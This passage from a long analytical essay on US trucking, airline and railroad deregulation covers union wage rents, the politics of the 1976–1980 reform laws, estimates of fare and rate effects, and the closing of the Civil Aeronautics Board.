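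Belzer supported the claim by comparing $77.3 billion in lost earnings with $94.4 billion in gains to shippers. The first figure counts the entire fall in real pay, although manufacturing workers' pay was falling too. Subtracting the manufacturing decline reduces the cumulative loss per trucking employee from $54,279 to $39,157. Reducing the total loss by the same proportion would bring it to about $56 billion, or 59 percent of shippers' gains. Even that estimate could overstate the effect of deregulation, since new low-paid jobs can lower average pay without any existing worker taking a pay cut.

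The argument about working conditions is stronger. Truckload carriers were reporting a shortage of drivers by 1993, which suggests that some pay had fallen too low to attract and keep enough of them. But the problem was most evident at nonunion carriers, and it does not rule out that part of the earlier union premium was rent.

Whether the old wages were fair is a separate question, since someone could reasonably prefer that drivers receive the rent instead of large manufacturers. But closed entry was an inefficient way to raise drivers' pay, because shippers also had to pay for detours, empty trucks and owners' rent. Belzer recommended minimum-wage and overtime protection for drivers, and pay for all the time they worked, rather than a return to the old controls. These measures would not require limiting the number of carriers.

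### Why airline pay fell later

Deregulation hurt truckers immediately but airline workers only later. *Earnings, Rents, and Competition in the Airline Labor Market* (Hirsch and Macpherson, 2000) used household surveys from 1973 to 1997 and found that airline wages changed little just after deregulation. Relative earnings then fell markedly in the late 1980s and early 1990s. David Card compared the 1980 and 1990 censuses and estimated a decline of about 10 percent. Managers and secretaries lost about as much as pilots and flight attendants, although union members should have lost more if their unions had captured most of the rent.

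Hirsch and Macpherson give two possible explanations for the delay. Airline workers may have received little rent from regulation, or airlines and their unions may have kept enough market power after 1978 to preserve that rent for several years. The CAB's record gives some support to the first explanation, because airlines had spent much of the money from high fares on extra flights. The later decline fits the second explanation better.

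New competitors also threatened airline workers more slowly than truck drivers. One person with a truck could take freight from a union carrier, but a new airline needed aircraft, trained crews and space at airports. The Teamsters found it especially hard to organise truckers who owned their vehicles because labour law usually treated them as independent contractors. By contrast, *Wage Determination in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Hirsch, 2006) reports that about 49 percent of airline workers belonged to unions in 1973–78, and that the share was almost the same in 2005.

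Those unions could still threaten to stop an airline from flying, but they had little to gain from bankrupting it. They won higher pay after profitable years and accepted cuts when airlines were in trouble. Hirsch compared airline workers with people in similar occupations between 1995 and 2006, allowing for education, experience and job skills. Union airline workers earned about 26 percent more than their counterparts, and nonunion airline workers about 2 percent more. The CAB had closed more than a decade earlier, so its controls could not have been sustaining the union premium. A large union premium in the 1970s is therefore weak evidence that airline regulation was raising workers' pay, unless the premium fell when the controls ended.

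### Workers as part of "the industry"

Stigler wrote that regulation operates mainly for the benefit of the industry. If Rose is right, the owners of trucking firms received less than a third of the rent, so Stigler's claim fits trucking only if "the industry" includes the firms' unionised employees. Peltzman's version of the theory explains this division more easily because it allows a regulator to seek support from several groups.

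Hoffa's national contract came 29 years after Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1935, so it can't have been the benefit that persuaded Congress. But the workers' gains help explain why the controls lasted. The Teamsters had hundreds of thousands of members whose jobs were at stake, which gave the carriers' side far more votes than the firms' owners could provide.

In 1971 the Department of Transportation proposed looser controls on trucking, but the White House would not actively support the plan because the Teamsters opposed it. According to Moore, the union was one of the few that sympathised with the Republican party. The Teamsters and the American Trucking Associations later fought deregulation together and prevented Congress from abolishing all economic controls.

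In 1982 a federal jury convicted the Teamsters' president, Roy Williams, and four other men of conspiring to bribe Senator Howard Cannon, who chaired the committee handling the trucking bill, with a favourable deal on land that a union pension fund owned. Prosecutors did not charge Cannon, who supported the 1980 Act.

Airline unions mostly opposed deregulation too, but they won more concessions. The 1978 Act cancelled the Mutual Aid Pact and gave experienced workers who lost their jobs a right to be hired first by other airlines. It also promised them payments, which Congress never funded. The 1980 trucking law made "fair wages" one of the ICC's goals but contained no similar job protection. In 1981 the Teamsters asked Congress for priority in rehiring, which airline workers had obtained before their industry's controls ended.

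## How deregulation passed, 1974–1980

In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress to loosen the controls on railroads, trucks and barges, but his bill never got out of committee. A presidential task force in the mid-1960s went further and recommended removing legal barriers to entry for truckers and airlines. That didn't lead to a law either, according to Moore's *Deregulating Transportation* (early 1978). As late as 1975, deregulation seemed to have no political constituency outside universities, according to Altshuler's *The politics of deregulation*. By the end of 1980, Congress had loosened the controls on railroads and trucks and set a date for closing the CAB.

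### The Kennedy hearings

In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy chaired a Judiciary subcommittee on administrative procedure, whose vague remit let him investigate almost any agency. He hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later became a Supreme Court justice, and they chose the airlines. At hearings in 1974 and 1975, Kennedy asked CAB members and airline executives questions that Breyer had prepared. According to *An Elephants' Graveyard* (Langlois, 2021), the hardest one to answer was why flights within California and Texas cost so much less than interstate flights of the same length.

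The Board's habits made it easy to criticize. According to the Hoover Institution, a CAB employee named Roach had the job of writing the justification for giving a route to a particular airline. His superiors told him only the airline's name, so he made up the reasons, and the Board did not change a word. *What caused airline deregulation*, by McDonnell, quotes the economists Roger Noll and Bruce Owen, who later described the Board's rules on the size of a coach seat and the amount of meat in a sandwich.

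Kennedy's subcommittee could publicise all this, but aviation bills went through the Commerce Committee, where Senator Howard Cannon was initially sceptical.

### Ford's proposals and the 1976 rail law

President Ford sent Congress an airline bill in 1975, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have given existing airlines more freedom over fares and, mainly after 1981, over routes, but the Board could still have kept new airlines out. Levine noted at the time that few airlines or lenders supported even these changes.

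Ford had more leverage over the railroads, because the bankrupt lines in the Northeast needed federal money. His administration would support the funding only if Congress also loosened regulation. The Railroad Revitalization and Regulatory Reform Act of 1976, known as the 4-R Act, barred the ICC from rejecting a rate as too low if it covered the variable cost of carrying the freight. Under that rule the railroads could have kept their low rate in the Ingot Molds case. The ICC could reject a rate as too high only if the railroad had "market dominance".

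Congress left the ICC to define market dominance, and the ICC defined it broadly. It presumed that a railroad was dominant if it carried at least 70 percent of a market's traffic, if its rate was at least 160 percent of variable cost, or if its customers had invested so much in rail equipment that they could not practically switch. By the Commission's own estimate, 48.5 percent of rail traffic met at least one of these tests. Competition already kept rates low on much of the rest, so permission to raise them was worth little. Moore concluded that any serious trucking or airline reform would have to be written so that an unfriendly commission could not frustrate it.

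### The CAB under Robson and Kahn

Ford made John Robson, a lawyer, chairman of the CAB in 1975. The Board began cautiously, by relaxing the rules for charter flights. The scheduled airlines responded with discounts, which Moore thought were partly meant to persuade the public that it didn't need a new law.

In June 1977 President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who had run New York's utility commission, to chair the Civil Aeronautics Board. Kahn warned the heads of the Board's divisions that he might replace them. "When a lawyer told me I couldn't do something, I got a new lawyer," he said in the Miller Center's *Alfred E. Kahn Oral History*.

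Kahn arrived at the Board planning to deregulate gradually, with no intention of closing it. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, Kahn (1986) recalled thinking that the airlines would need time to adjust after forty years of protection. After some months he decided that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved. For example, the Board had encouraged charter flights as a source of cheap seats, then rejected some of the scheduled airlines' fare cuts to protect the charter companies. In *Deregulation* (1990), Kahn wrote that he and his colleagues set out to change the industry so thoroughly that nobody could reverse it.

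### Air cargo, then passengers

The first complete reform covered air cargo, which made up less than half of 1 percent of domestic freight. Federal Express, founded in 1971, delivered packages in jets small enough to be exempt from CAB control. In 1975 it asked to fly five larger ones. The Board, which had not approved a new cargo airline since 1956, refused, so the company flew several small jets along the same busy routes at an extra cost of about $12 million a year. Langlois thinks the Board's reformers later deliberately withheld relief to push Congress to act.

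Carter signed the air cargo law in November 1977. Starting a year later, the Board had to give any American applicant a cargo certificate within 180 days unless it found the applicant not "fit, willing, and able". It could no longer refuse because the public didn't need another carrier. Cargo airlines could set their own rates, and the Board could no longer suspend a rate while it investigated, although it could still strike down discriminatory or predatory rates. All the specialist cargo airlines supported the law, and the big passenger airlines opposed it only mildly.

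Passenger service was much harder to deregulate. In September 1977 Senator Daniel Inouye called the arguments for automatic entry "pure nonsense". Carter's transportation secretary, Brock Adams, was reluctant until Carter rebuked him, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Jimmy Carter (1977-1981)*. Partly because its members knew so little about the subject, the Commerce Committee needed 22 drafting sessions before it approved a bill by 11 votes to 2.

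The committee's bill let airlines raise fares by up to 5 percent or cut them by up to 35 percent without the Board's permission. Each airline could at first add one route a year without approval, and could keep competitors from using this provision to enter three of its own routes. A new airline had to show only that its service was "consistent with" the public convenience and necessity, whereas under the old law it had to show that the public required the service.

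The Airline Deregulation Act, which Carter signed in October 1978, went further. It allowed fare cuts of 50 percent and required opponents of a new service to prove that it would harm the public. It also set dates for ending the remaining controls, with domestic route control to expire at the close of 1981, fare control at the start of 1983, and the Board itself at the start of 1985. Because of these dates, a later Board could slow deregulation but not stop it, which addressed the problem that the 4-R Act had exposed.

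### The ICC and the Motor Carrier Act

In early 1978 the ICC, unlike the CAB, still opposed any change to its authority, Moore reported, and was trying to show that it could achieve the aims of deregulation by itself. Under Daniel O'Neal, whom Carter had made chairman in 1977, it enlarged the zones around cities in which truckers needed no certificate, held hearings on easier entry and began to examine the rate bureaus. Ford and Carter also filled vacancies with commissioners who favoured competition. In 1980 Darius Gaskins, an economist who had worked under Kahn at the CAB, became chairman.

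These appointments changed what the truckers could gain by lobbying. While the ICC protected them, their allies in Congress only had to block bills, which is fairly easy in a legislature with two chambers and many committees. Once the ICC began admitting competitors, blocking a bill left the Commission free to admit more. The truckers now needed Congress to pass a law restraining the ICC, and Carter could veto it.

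Kennedy held hearings on trucking in October 1977, this time as chairman of the antitrust subcommittee, and in June 1979 he and Carter sent Congress a bill. Carter threatened to veto anything too weak, but the Motor Carrier Act he signed on 1 July 1980 was more modest than he had wanted.

Much of the Act confirmed what the ICC was already doing. Applicants still had to show that they were fit and that their service would be useful to the public. But a protesting carrier now had to prove that the new service was inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity, and a loss of revenue alone was not enough proof. Carriers could also raise or lower their own rates by up to 10 percent a year without ICC intervention. Rate bureaus kept their exemption from antitrust law, but the Act narrowed it.

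### The Staggers Act

By then the federal government owned Conrail, which Congress had formed from the bankrupt northeastern railroads and which started out losing more than $30 million a quarter. Langlois thinks that owning a railroad under ICC control did as much as any belief in markets to win the Carter administration over to deregulation. Brock Adams proposed a bill that would have removed nearly all of the Commission's power over railroads, but shippers who depended on a single railroad objected, and Congress compromised.

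The Staggers Rail Act of October 1980 kept limits on rates where a railroad had market dominance and freed most other rates, so that in practice about 60 percent of traffic moved at market rates. It also let railroads sign private contracts with shippers. Entry had long since stopped being the main issue in rail. Railroads wanted to get rid of track, and the Act made it easier for them to abandon lines or merge.

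### Had the industries already lost their rents?

In 1978, Moore wrote that if trucking regulation existed to benefit organised groups, there was little hope that Congress would act, because the winners from reform would each gain little and the losers would each lose a lot. His prediction allows a fair test of capture theory because he made it two years before Congress acted.

The other laws are not equally strong evidence against the theory. *Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* distinguishes the air cargo and railroad industries, which wanted deregulation, from the passenger airline and trucking industries, which did not. But the airlines were divided, and United, Pan American, Frontier, Hughes Air West and PSA favoured reform by early 1978. Kahn attributes United's support to the CAB's repeated refusals to let it enter new markets or leave old ones. United's competitors said it favoured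 reform because it expected its large network to give it an advantage.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, tried to reconcile the theory with these events. Regulation can destroy the rents it creates, because firms spend them on costly service or lose business to unregulated competitors. When little is left to share, the groups that supported the controls stop defending them.

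This fits the railroads best. Regulation protected them from price-cutting but also made them keep unprofitable track, and by the 1970s many thought this a bad bargain. But they did not favor competition in general, and in 1978 they still opposed deregulating trucking, which would lower truckers' rates. Moore expected railroad managers to accept deregulation for themselves once trucking was even partly deregulated, and the order of the two 1980 laws is consistent with that.

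The airlines fit this explanation less well. McDonnell reports that their returns had dropped below those in manufacturing by the early 1970s, but the trunk airlines had also done badly in 1961 and 1962, and that did not lead to deregulation. Most of the industry also would not have fought so hard to keep regulation if it had been worthless. A weak airline could earn a poor return under the CAB and still reasonably fear bankruptcy without it. The banks and insurance companies that had lent heavily to the airlines could reasonably fear the same thing, and they also opposed the bill.

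Peltzman's explanation that shrinking rents led to reform has the order of events backwards for trucking. Certificate prices collapsed only after the ICC had begun to admit more competitors, so reform destroyed the rents. At most, the large general-freight carriers' rents might have shrunk eventually anyway, since these carriers were already losing tonnage to private and exempt trucks.

### Why the agencies gave up their own powers

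Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) covers airlines, trucking and telecommunications, but not railroads. They were struck that "some of the most politically potent of American industries" had fought reform alongside organised labour and lost (quoted in Notice & Comment's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas*), and equally struck that the commissions had led the way. They give most weight to ideas in explaining the outcome. Economists had agreed on the case for reform, leaders in both parties took it up, and elite opinion "converged in support of reform".

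*Revisionism Revised?* (Levine 1981) rejects the objection that Kahn was an unusual regulator because he was a professor with a job to go back to. Robson and Marvin Cohen, Kahn's successor, were practising lawyers without tenure, and the Board's career staff also came to support deregulation. Capture theory is also supposed to explain who gets appointed. If an industry controls its regulator, presidents should not be able to fill the agency with people who want to abolish it.

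Levine then defended a version of public-interest theory, arguing that Congress had made a well-meant mistake in 1938, during the Depression, and corrected it once economists had shown its cost. He had earlier seen the Act as a favour to the industry, but now admitted that he had struggled to reconcile that view with the debates, in which Senator McCarran denied that the bill would keep out new airlines.

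I would not rely on those debates, because the airlines' trade association had drafted the legislation, and a sponsor of a protective law has every reason to deny that it is protective. Levine had also worked under Kahn at the CAB, so he was judging a reform he had helped to carry out. He also has to explain why the correction took forty years, when cheap flights had operated in California since 1949. His evidence on 1978 is much better than his evidence on 1938. The Board asked Congress to close it, which an agency serving its industry or seeking power for itself would not be expected to do.

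The ICC's record gives this account less support. Its first concessions look like an attempt to keep its powers, and it went further only after presidents had changed its membership. The power of appointment therefore mattered a great deal at both agencies, and the industries had no comparable control over appointments once a president decided to fight for reform.

### Public attention and inflation

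Presidents had proposed reform before, so something must have made it more attractive to fight for in the 1970s. Levine and Forrence (1990), in *Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda*, emphasise public scrutiny. Officials have room to favour an industry or pursue their own preferences while few voters follow their agency's work, and they lose some of that room when an issue reaches the public agenda. McDonnell similarly describes Congress as leaving agencies alone until complaints make them a political liability.

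This explanation fits airlines well. Passengers paid the fare themselves and could compare it with the price of a flight within California. The hearings turned the Board's routine decisions into news. Early results also helped. Altshuler points out that the CAB began loosening its controls during an economic upturn, so for a while fares fell as profits rose.

Freight rates are much less visible. Moore thought that voters had little interest in trucking and that consumer groups, though sympathetic, would not give it their best efforts. Many shippers were nervous about reform because they might lose a favourable rate or see a competitor get one. Inflation, which had become the country's main domestic worry after the oil crisis of 1973, brought trucking to public attention. Carter told voters that ICC rules added billions to the cost of food and manufactured goods. According to Altshuler, nobody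 expected deregulation to reduce inflation by much, but it was one of the few remedies that would not obviously harm the rest of the economy.

Railroad bankruptcies forced Congress to address the industry's problems whether or not voters cared about freight rates. But attention does not determine what Congress will do. The troubles of truckers and airlines drew plenty of attention in the 1930s, and Congress responded by imposing the controls.

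### Liberals and the consumer movement

The left helped turn reform toward deregulation. In *The Ideological Origins of Deregulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the legal historian Reuel Schiller argues that most Americans learned to distrust agencies from Vietnam, Watergate and bestselling writers rather than from Chicago economists. Those writers, including Charles Reich and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, drew on scholars such as Kolko. Nader's colleagues testified regularly at congressional hearings on deregulation.

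This helps explain why a liberal such as Kennedy led the campaign, and why the lobby for the airline bill included Nader's followers, conservative Republicans, retailers, students and retired people. Many of the same activists had just won new agencies for safety and the environment, so general hostility to the state cannot be the whole explanation. Altshuler's more practical explanation is that by the mid-1970s a conservative backlash had ended the consumer movement's hopes for more safety and environmental regulation, so its leaders pursued lower prices instead, even though this meant siding with business against their old allies in the unions.

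Consumer support mattered most in airline deregulation. Nader had also called for abolishing the ICC, but the White House and the new commissioners did more to bring about trucking deregulation, and the railroads themselves supported deregulating rail.

Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* has a chapter on industries where reform made less progress, including milk marketing and merchant shipping. Economists had criticised protection in both industries for years, and consumers buy milk far more often than plane tickets.

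## Prices, service and safety after deregulation

In the decade after 1978, the average inflation-adjusted air fare per mile fell by 2.0 percent a year. In the decade before, according to Borenstein and Rose, it had fallen by 2.1 percent a year, and traffic had grown faster. Better aircraft would probably have kept lowering costs whoever set the fares, so the fall in fares alone is not evidence that deregulation worked.

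Fuel prices distort comparisons over shorter periods. Richards (2007), in *Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?*, shows that airlines' fuel costs rose immediately after deregulation and returned to roughly their old level by 1983. A study that ended in 1981 would therefore make deregulation look worse than one that ended in 1985.

### What fares would have been under the CAB

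The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tried to estimate what passengers would have paid if the CAB had kept control. They started with the Board's formula from its last years, which based coach fares on distance and charged less per mile on longer trips. They adjusted the formula for later years and compared the fares it gave with what passengers actually paid.

*The Fare Skies* (Brookings, 1997) reports that fares fell by 33 percent after inflation between 1976 and 1993, and attributes at least 60 percent of that fall to deregulation. In constant dollars, a ticket that cost $100 in 1976 cost $67 in 1993 and would have cost about $87 under regulation. By 1996 travellers were paying 28 percent less than the estimated regulated fare.

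Officials update the formula using the airlines' actual costs, which competition may already have lowered. To allow for this, Morrison and Winston raised their estimate of the regulated fare by 8.7 percent for the years after 1983.

Richards thinks the formula was already too high because it gave the price of an unrestricted coach ticket. Many people paid less, and the average fare in 1977 was about 80 percent of the formula. The Board had also refused to let airlines charge passengers for inefficiency. By its standards for 1977, it would have rejected any fare increase above about 1 percent, even though the airlines were earning 5.1 percent on their investment against its target of 12 percent. Later updates to the formula dropped those efficiency tests. Richards concludes that passengers saved little, if anything, until shortly before the terrorist attacks of 2001.

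Borenstein and Rose show that the estimated gain from deregulation depends heavily on such choices. Fares in 2011 were about 26 percent below the formula, which suggests that consumers gained roughly $31 billion that year. The table applies the different adjustments to a trip with a formula fare of $200 and an actual fare of $148.

| Assumption about continued regulation | Regulated fare | Saving from deregulation |
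|---|---|---|
| The formula is right | $200 | 26% |
| Costs would have been 8.7% higher | $217 | 32% |
| Discounts would have kept average fares 15% below the formula | $170 | 13% |
| Airlines would have filled 83% of seats, as they did in 2011, instead of the formula's 55% | $146 | None |

The last assumption is too generous to the CAB. Regulated airlines flew half-empty because they could not compete on price, so deregulation caused much of the later increase in filled seats. Still, better booking software would have helped under any system, and the Board might have raised its target for filled seats. The adjustment for discounts is harder to dismiss because airlines were already offering them in 1977. Passengers probably saved money, but less than $31 billion a year.

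An earlier estimate, from Morrison and Winston's *The Economic Effects of Airline Deregulation* (1986), included service as well as fares and put the gains at about $6 billion a year for travellers and another $2.5 billion for airlines. Their model held total travel constant and predicted how people would divide it between flying and other transport. The estimate was too low because it left out trips that people took only because flying had become cheaper.

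### Which passengers gained

Fares fell most on long routes, where the CAB had set them furthest above cost. Richards found that the average fare on trips of up to 250 miles rose from 98 percent of the formula fare in 1979 to 136 percent in 1988, and was still 133 percent in 2005.

Competition from low-fare airlines made a large difference to fares on short routes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Competition in the U.S. Domestic Airline Industry* (1999) compared routes under 750 miles that had a low-fare airline in 1997 with those that did not. Average fares in both groups were about $60 in 1979. By 1997 the average was $84 on routes with a low-fare airline, a 36 percent decrease after inflation. On the other routes, inflation-adjusted fares were substantially higher than before deregulation, though part of that increase may have brought fares closer to cost.

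Small cities gained less than large ones. Morrison and Winston estimated that fares in 1996 were 29 percent below the regulated level on routes involving the largest airports, 17 percent below at small airports and slightly below at the smallest. They attributed about half of the fare gap between small and large airports to emptier planes, 40 percent to smaller aircraft and 10 percent to weaker competition.

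After deregulation, daily departures rose moderately at small airports and slightly at the smallest, although many people had expected small cities to lose flights. Departures rose partly because airlines reorganised their networks around hubs, large airports where passengers change planes. One flight to a hub gives a small town connections to dozens of cities. After adjusting for longer trips, Borenstein and Rose found that a smaller share of passengers changed planes in 2011 than in 1979.

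Flying became less comfortable because airlines reduced the space between seats and fewer seats were empty. Bailey points out in *Airline Deregulation* (1992) that people say they want more room and better meals but usually buy the cheaper ticket. The share of flights that were late, cancelled or diverted also rose, from about 20 percent in 1988 to 27 percent in 2000. Borenstein and Rose mainly blame governments for not expanding airports and air traffic control as traffic grew.

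Morrison and Winston (1989), in *Enhancing the Performance of the Deregulated Air Transportation System*, studied 3,593 round trips on five routes in 1983 and estimated that passengers would pay about $34 to shorten a journey by an hour, but only $3 for a flight that left an hour closer to their preferred time. If these estimates are right, most travellers got little from the extra flights that the CAB's high fares had paid for, although Morrison and Winston thought business travellers might value those flights much more.

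### Truck and rail rates

In 1983 Moore asked large companies what they had paid for freight since 1975. Their rates for full truckloads fell about 25 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1982. Rates for smaller shipments fell less, as expected, since fewer new carriers entered that business. Because some of the companies had lobbied for deregulation, Moore also surveyed others. Their answers were similar, but only 27 percent of them supplied usable figures.

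Carriers' published rates were less encouraging. The general truckload rate between Los Angeles and Denver was about the same in 1982 as in 1977. Moore thought carriers were undercutting these general rates with special rates for particular goods.

The recession would also have lowered rates, but evidence from Florida helps separate its effect from that of deregulation. The state removed all entry and rate controls on trucking within its borders on 1 July 1980. Mabley and Strack report rates from Tampa to eight other places in March 1980 and March 1981. For shipments of 5,800 pounds, the rate for the highest-priced class of goods fell by 41 to 54 percent on six of the eight routes. The rate for the lowest-priced class fell by 2.6 percent on most routes. The end of value-of-service pricing, unlike a recession alone, would explain why the rate for the highest-priced class fell so much further.

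Railroad rates fell more slowly at first, by about 9 percent after inflation between 1978 and 1982, according to Moore's survey. Econlib reports that an index of rail rates fell by 45 percent after inflation between 1984 and 1999, though new technology must account for some of that.

The effect of deregulation on railroads is clearer in fruit and vegetable traffic. Rail shipments of both fell by more than 80 percent between 1969 and 1978. In 1979 the ICC stopped regulating their rates, and railroads began charging less when demand was low and filling cars that used to return empty. This traffic more than doubled in three years, while most other rail freight grew modestly or not at all. Expensive fuel also helped railroads compete with trucks, but it probably doesn't explain the difference, since it should have helped them with other goods too.

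Railroads' profits more than doubled between 1978 and 1981, even as their average rates fell. They did this partly by cutting jobs and abandoning track. By July 1983 Conrail had abandoned 2,600 miles, which made up about 15 percent of its track but had carried about 1 percent of its business. Long-term contracts also gave customers a reason to invest in the railroads. Hoosier Energy advanced the Illinois Central Gulf $9 million to improve its roadbed in return for a lower rate.

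Captive shippers, which have no practical alternative to a single railroad, did less well. They make up about 20 percent of the railroads' business and pay higher rates than other customers. Econlib considers the cost to the economy very small, but the higher rates are still a burden on a power station that can get its coal from only one railroad.

### Checking the forecasts

GAO's 1977 estimates implied that less regulated airlines could have cut fares by 18 to 34 percent. Morrison and Winston's results fall within that range, but Richards's do not.

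GAO correctly forecast that planes would be fuller. Richards attributes most of the change to smaller aircraft, but Richards's figures imply that the average flight carried about 97 passengers in 1983 and 106 in 2004. GAO was too pessimistic when it warned that some routes might have fewer flights. Between 1984 and 2011, the number of domestic flights nearly doubled, and the number of routes with nonstop service rose by more than 60 percent.

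Some supporters of deregulation made a more serious mistake in expecting the mere threat of a new competitor to keep fares low on routes with only one airline, an idea called contestability. But fares were markedly higher on those routes and fell when a second or third airline arrived. Few people foresaw how important hubs would become or how much fares would vary between passengers on the same flight.

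The trucking industry predicted that deregulation would bring price wars, after which a few large firms would control the market, and that small towns would lose service. By 2004 its main trade association had nearly 38,000 members, more than twice the number of carriers the ICC had licensed in 1978. When the ICC surveyed 1,200 shippers in small communities, 10 percent of those receiving freight said service had become easier to get, 3.3 percent said it had become harder, and the rest saw no change. The survey covered only the first eighteen months after the 1980 Act, but it did not show the predicted loss of service.

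### New airlines, failures and hub fares

By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 that had flown jets under regulation. Only seven of the newcomers were still operating in 1990. By the early 2010s two were left, Southwest and America West, which had bought USAir and taken its name. Older airlines also failed or merged, and six of the original 23 remained at the end of 2011.

Economists measure airline competition route by route rather than by the number of airlines in the country, because an airline that flies only in Florida is no use to someone going from Chicago to Denver. They add the squares of the airlines' market shares on each route, so two equal competitors give a score of 0.5, and more competition lowers it. The average score fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986, then rose to about 0.46 in 2008–11 as mergers and failures undid some of the early improvement.

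The same disagreement continues today. *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, quotes critics who say that American, Delta, United and Southwest control 80 percent of the domestic market. ITIF replies that competition on individual routes has increased.

Spirit Airlines, a large low-fare carrier, shut down on 2 May 2026 after 34 years. It blamed oil prices, which the war with Iran had pushed up, but it had been losing money since 2020 and had filed for bankruptcy twice in less than two years. The closure affected about 17,000 jobs, according to This Was News' *News on May 02, 2026* (2026), which summarises an Associated Press report. The Trump administration considered a bailout but did not reach a deal. Days later, Spirit's lawyer apologised in court to Americans "who may now be priced entirely out", according to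 The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget* (2026).

Severin Borenstein's research explains why low-fare airlines struggle at a hub that one airline dominates. The dominant airline offers the most flights and destinations, and its frequent-flyer points are worth more to people who live nearby. It may also control the gates that new airlines need. Morrison and Winston put dollar values on some of these advantages in 1983, estimating that passengers would pay about $26 more per round trip to fly with an airline that had a hub at one end of the route, and another $32 for frequent-flyer points.

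Several studies have found higher fares at dominated airports. Some researchers attribute these fares to a larger share of business travellers, who buy expensive tickets. Borenstein and Rose answer that this does not rule out market power, because an airline can charge more when its customers are less willing to switch. They add that studies supporting the business-traveller explanation often identify leisure travellers by their cheap tickets, which makes the explanation circular.

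The Cato Institute's *Competition without Apology* makes a better objection. If dominance raises fares, they should rise most where dominance grows most. Among hubs with one main airline, Memphis had the largest increase in concentration between 1984 and 1988, yet fares there rose by only 0.7 percent. Borenstein and Rose report that fare differences between airports narrowed after 1996 as low-fare airlines expanded. Dominance probably raises fares, but a low-fare competitor can limit the effect.

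The Department of Transportation could have refused the airline mergers that followed deregulation. The CAB had usually approved a merger only to save a failing airline, but the department approved eight between 1986 and early 1989. Morrison and Winston studied six mergers from 1986–87 and found that three left travellers worse off. The other three helped travellers, but only if frequent-flyer benefits continued.

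### Safety

The Federal Aviation Administration, which was separate from the CAB, kept its authority over safety after 1978. Opponents of deregulation feared that competition would still lead airlines to spend less on safety.

Accident rates, including fatal accident rates, kept falling after deregulation. Technology was making flying safer anyway, so this trend, like the one in fares, cannot show what would have happened under the CAB. It does make a large decline in safety unlikely. One study found that airlines went somewhat longer between engine overhauls, and others found some evidence that financial trouble affected safety, particularly at small airlines. Borenstein and Rose conclude that there is no evidence that airlines became less safe overall.

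Airlines also have a commercial reason to avoid accidents, but it seems a weak substitute for inspections. Morrison and Winston estimated that passengers would pay about $78 more per round trip to avoid an airline that had had a fatal accident in the previous six months. Other research, however, found that most accidents had little or no measurable effect on later demand.

The effect of deregulation on trucking safety is harder to judge. Fatal crashes involving large trucks became less frequent per mile in the two decades after 1980, but so did fatal crashes in general, as vehicles and roads improved and more people wore seat belts. Cheaper freight also meant more trucks on the road. Low pay and unpaid waiting time could encourage drivers to work dangerously long hours, and the fall in the crash rate does not rule that out.

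### Which results are evidence of capture

Fares, delays and accident rates mainly help to show whether deregulation was good policy. They are weaker evidence of capture, because a regulator can keep prices too high without being captured.

Evidence about who benefited from the controls is more relevant. Wilson Freight sold its Atlanta–Cincinnati rights for $6,000, six years after buying them for $2.45 million. Kahn (1988), in *Surprises of Airline Deregulation*, argued that the new airlines could charge so much less because the established airlines' costs had inflated behind the "protective wall of regulation". Truckers had defended limits on entry as a way to protect small towns. Their forecasts proved wrong, and that defence became much less convincing when towns kept their service without the limits. These results strengthen the case that the controls served carriers at the public's expense,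 but evidence that carriers caused the agencies to act this way has to come from before deregulation.

At a few crowded airports, established airlines kept some protection from newcomers. In 1985 the federal government created tradable rights to take off and land at four of these airports and gave most of them to airlines already flying there. Morrison and Winston estimated that fares at three of the airports in 1996 were 11 to 15 percent higher than fares for similar trips elsewhere. The limits served to reduce congestion, but giving the rights away free was another form of grandfathering.

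### The case for restoring airline regulation

The law professors Paul Dempsey and Ganesh Sitaraman (in *Why Flying Is Miserable*, 2023) argue that controlled competition served regions and workers better than deregulation did. *Airline deregulation wasn't cure-all*, from ILSR, an advocacy group for local economies, adds that low fares are too narrow a measure of success. In the four-year period it cites, fares dropped by more than 15 percent, but 20 airlines went bankrupt and United and US Air abandoned their pension obligations, so some of what passengers saved came from workers and creditors.

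Critics also argue that airlines cannot survive open competition, because their costs are largely fixed while demand rises and falls sharply. Airlines do lose money when demand drops. Between 2000 and 2002, demand fell by about 26 percent, but their labour costs fell by only 2 percent. Borenstein and Rose reply that investors kept putting money into the industry, and that airlines complained far more often about too much capacity than too little. In their simple model, changes in demand and fuel prices, combined with costs that adjust slowly, produced profit swings nearly as large as the real ones. Airlines can therefore lose heavily in bad years without the whole industry being unsustainable.

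The CAB probably would not have handled such a slump well. It based fares on costs, so it might have raised fares as passenger numbers fell, much as it did in 1969. Bankruptcy is hard on employees and shareholders, but most bankrupt airlines kept flying or merged, and when they dropped flights, competitors usually replaced them.

The critics' case is strongest for small cities and for short routes without a low-fare airline. Governments can subsidise flights to small cities directly, block harmful mergers, and open up gates and landing rights at crowded airports. Restoring entry controls would probably make the problem on short routes worse, because passengers there need a cheaper competitor and the CAB kept such airlines out for forty years.

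## The end of the CAB and ICC, and the federal functions that survive

The CAB closed at the end of 1984, on the date Congress had set six years earlier. Keeping it open would have required a new law, and by then the Board had lost the control over domestic routes and fares that established airlines had valued.

In 1978 Congress had not assigned all of the Board's other work to other agencies, so it passed the CAB Sunset Act in October 1984. The Department of Transportation, whose head serves in the President's cabinet, took over international routes, subsidies for small-city flights, the licensing of new airlines and the rules on how airlines treat passengers. It also reviewed airline mergers until 1989, when the Justice Department took over that work.

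Kahn, who had done more than anyone to bring about the Board's closure, came to doubt its value. *Sunsetting the ICC* (Stone and Landry, 2004) reports that he called the closure largely symbolic and thought the Board would have handled deregulation better than the department did. Witnesses at congressional hearings in 1987 had many complaints about the period since the closure, which gives his view some support. He also opposed abolishing the ICC, because he wanted someone to protect captive shippers.

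### Fifteen years without a closing date

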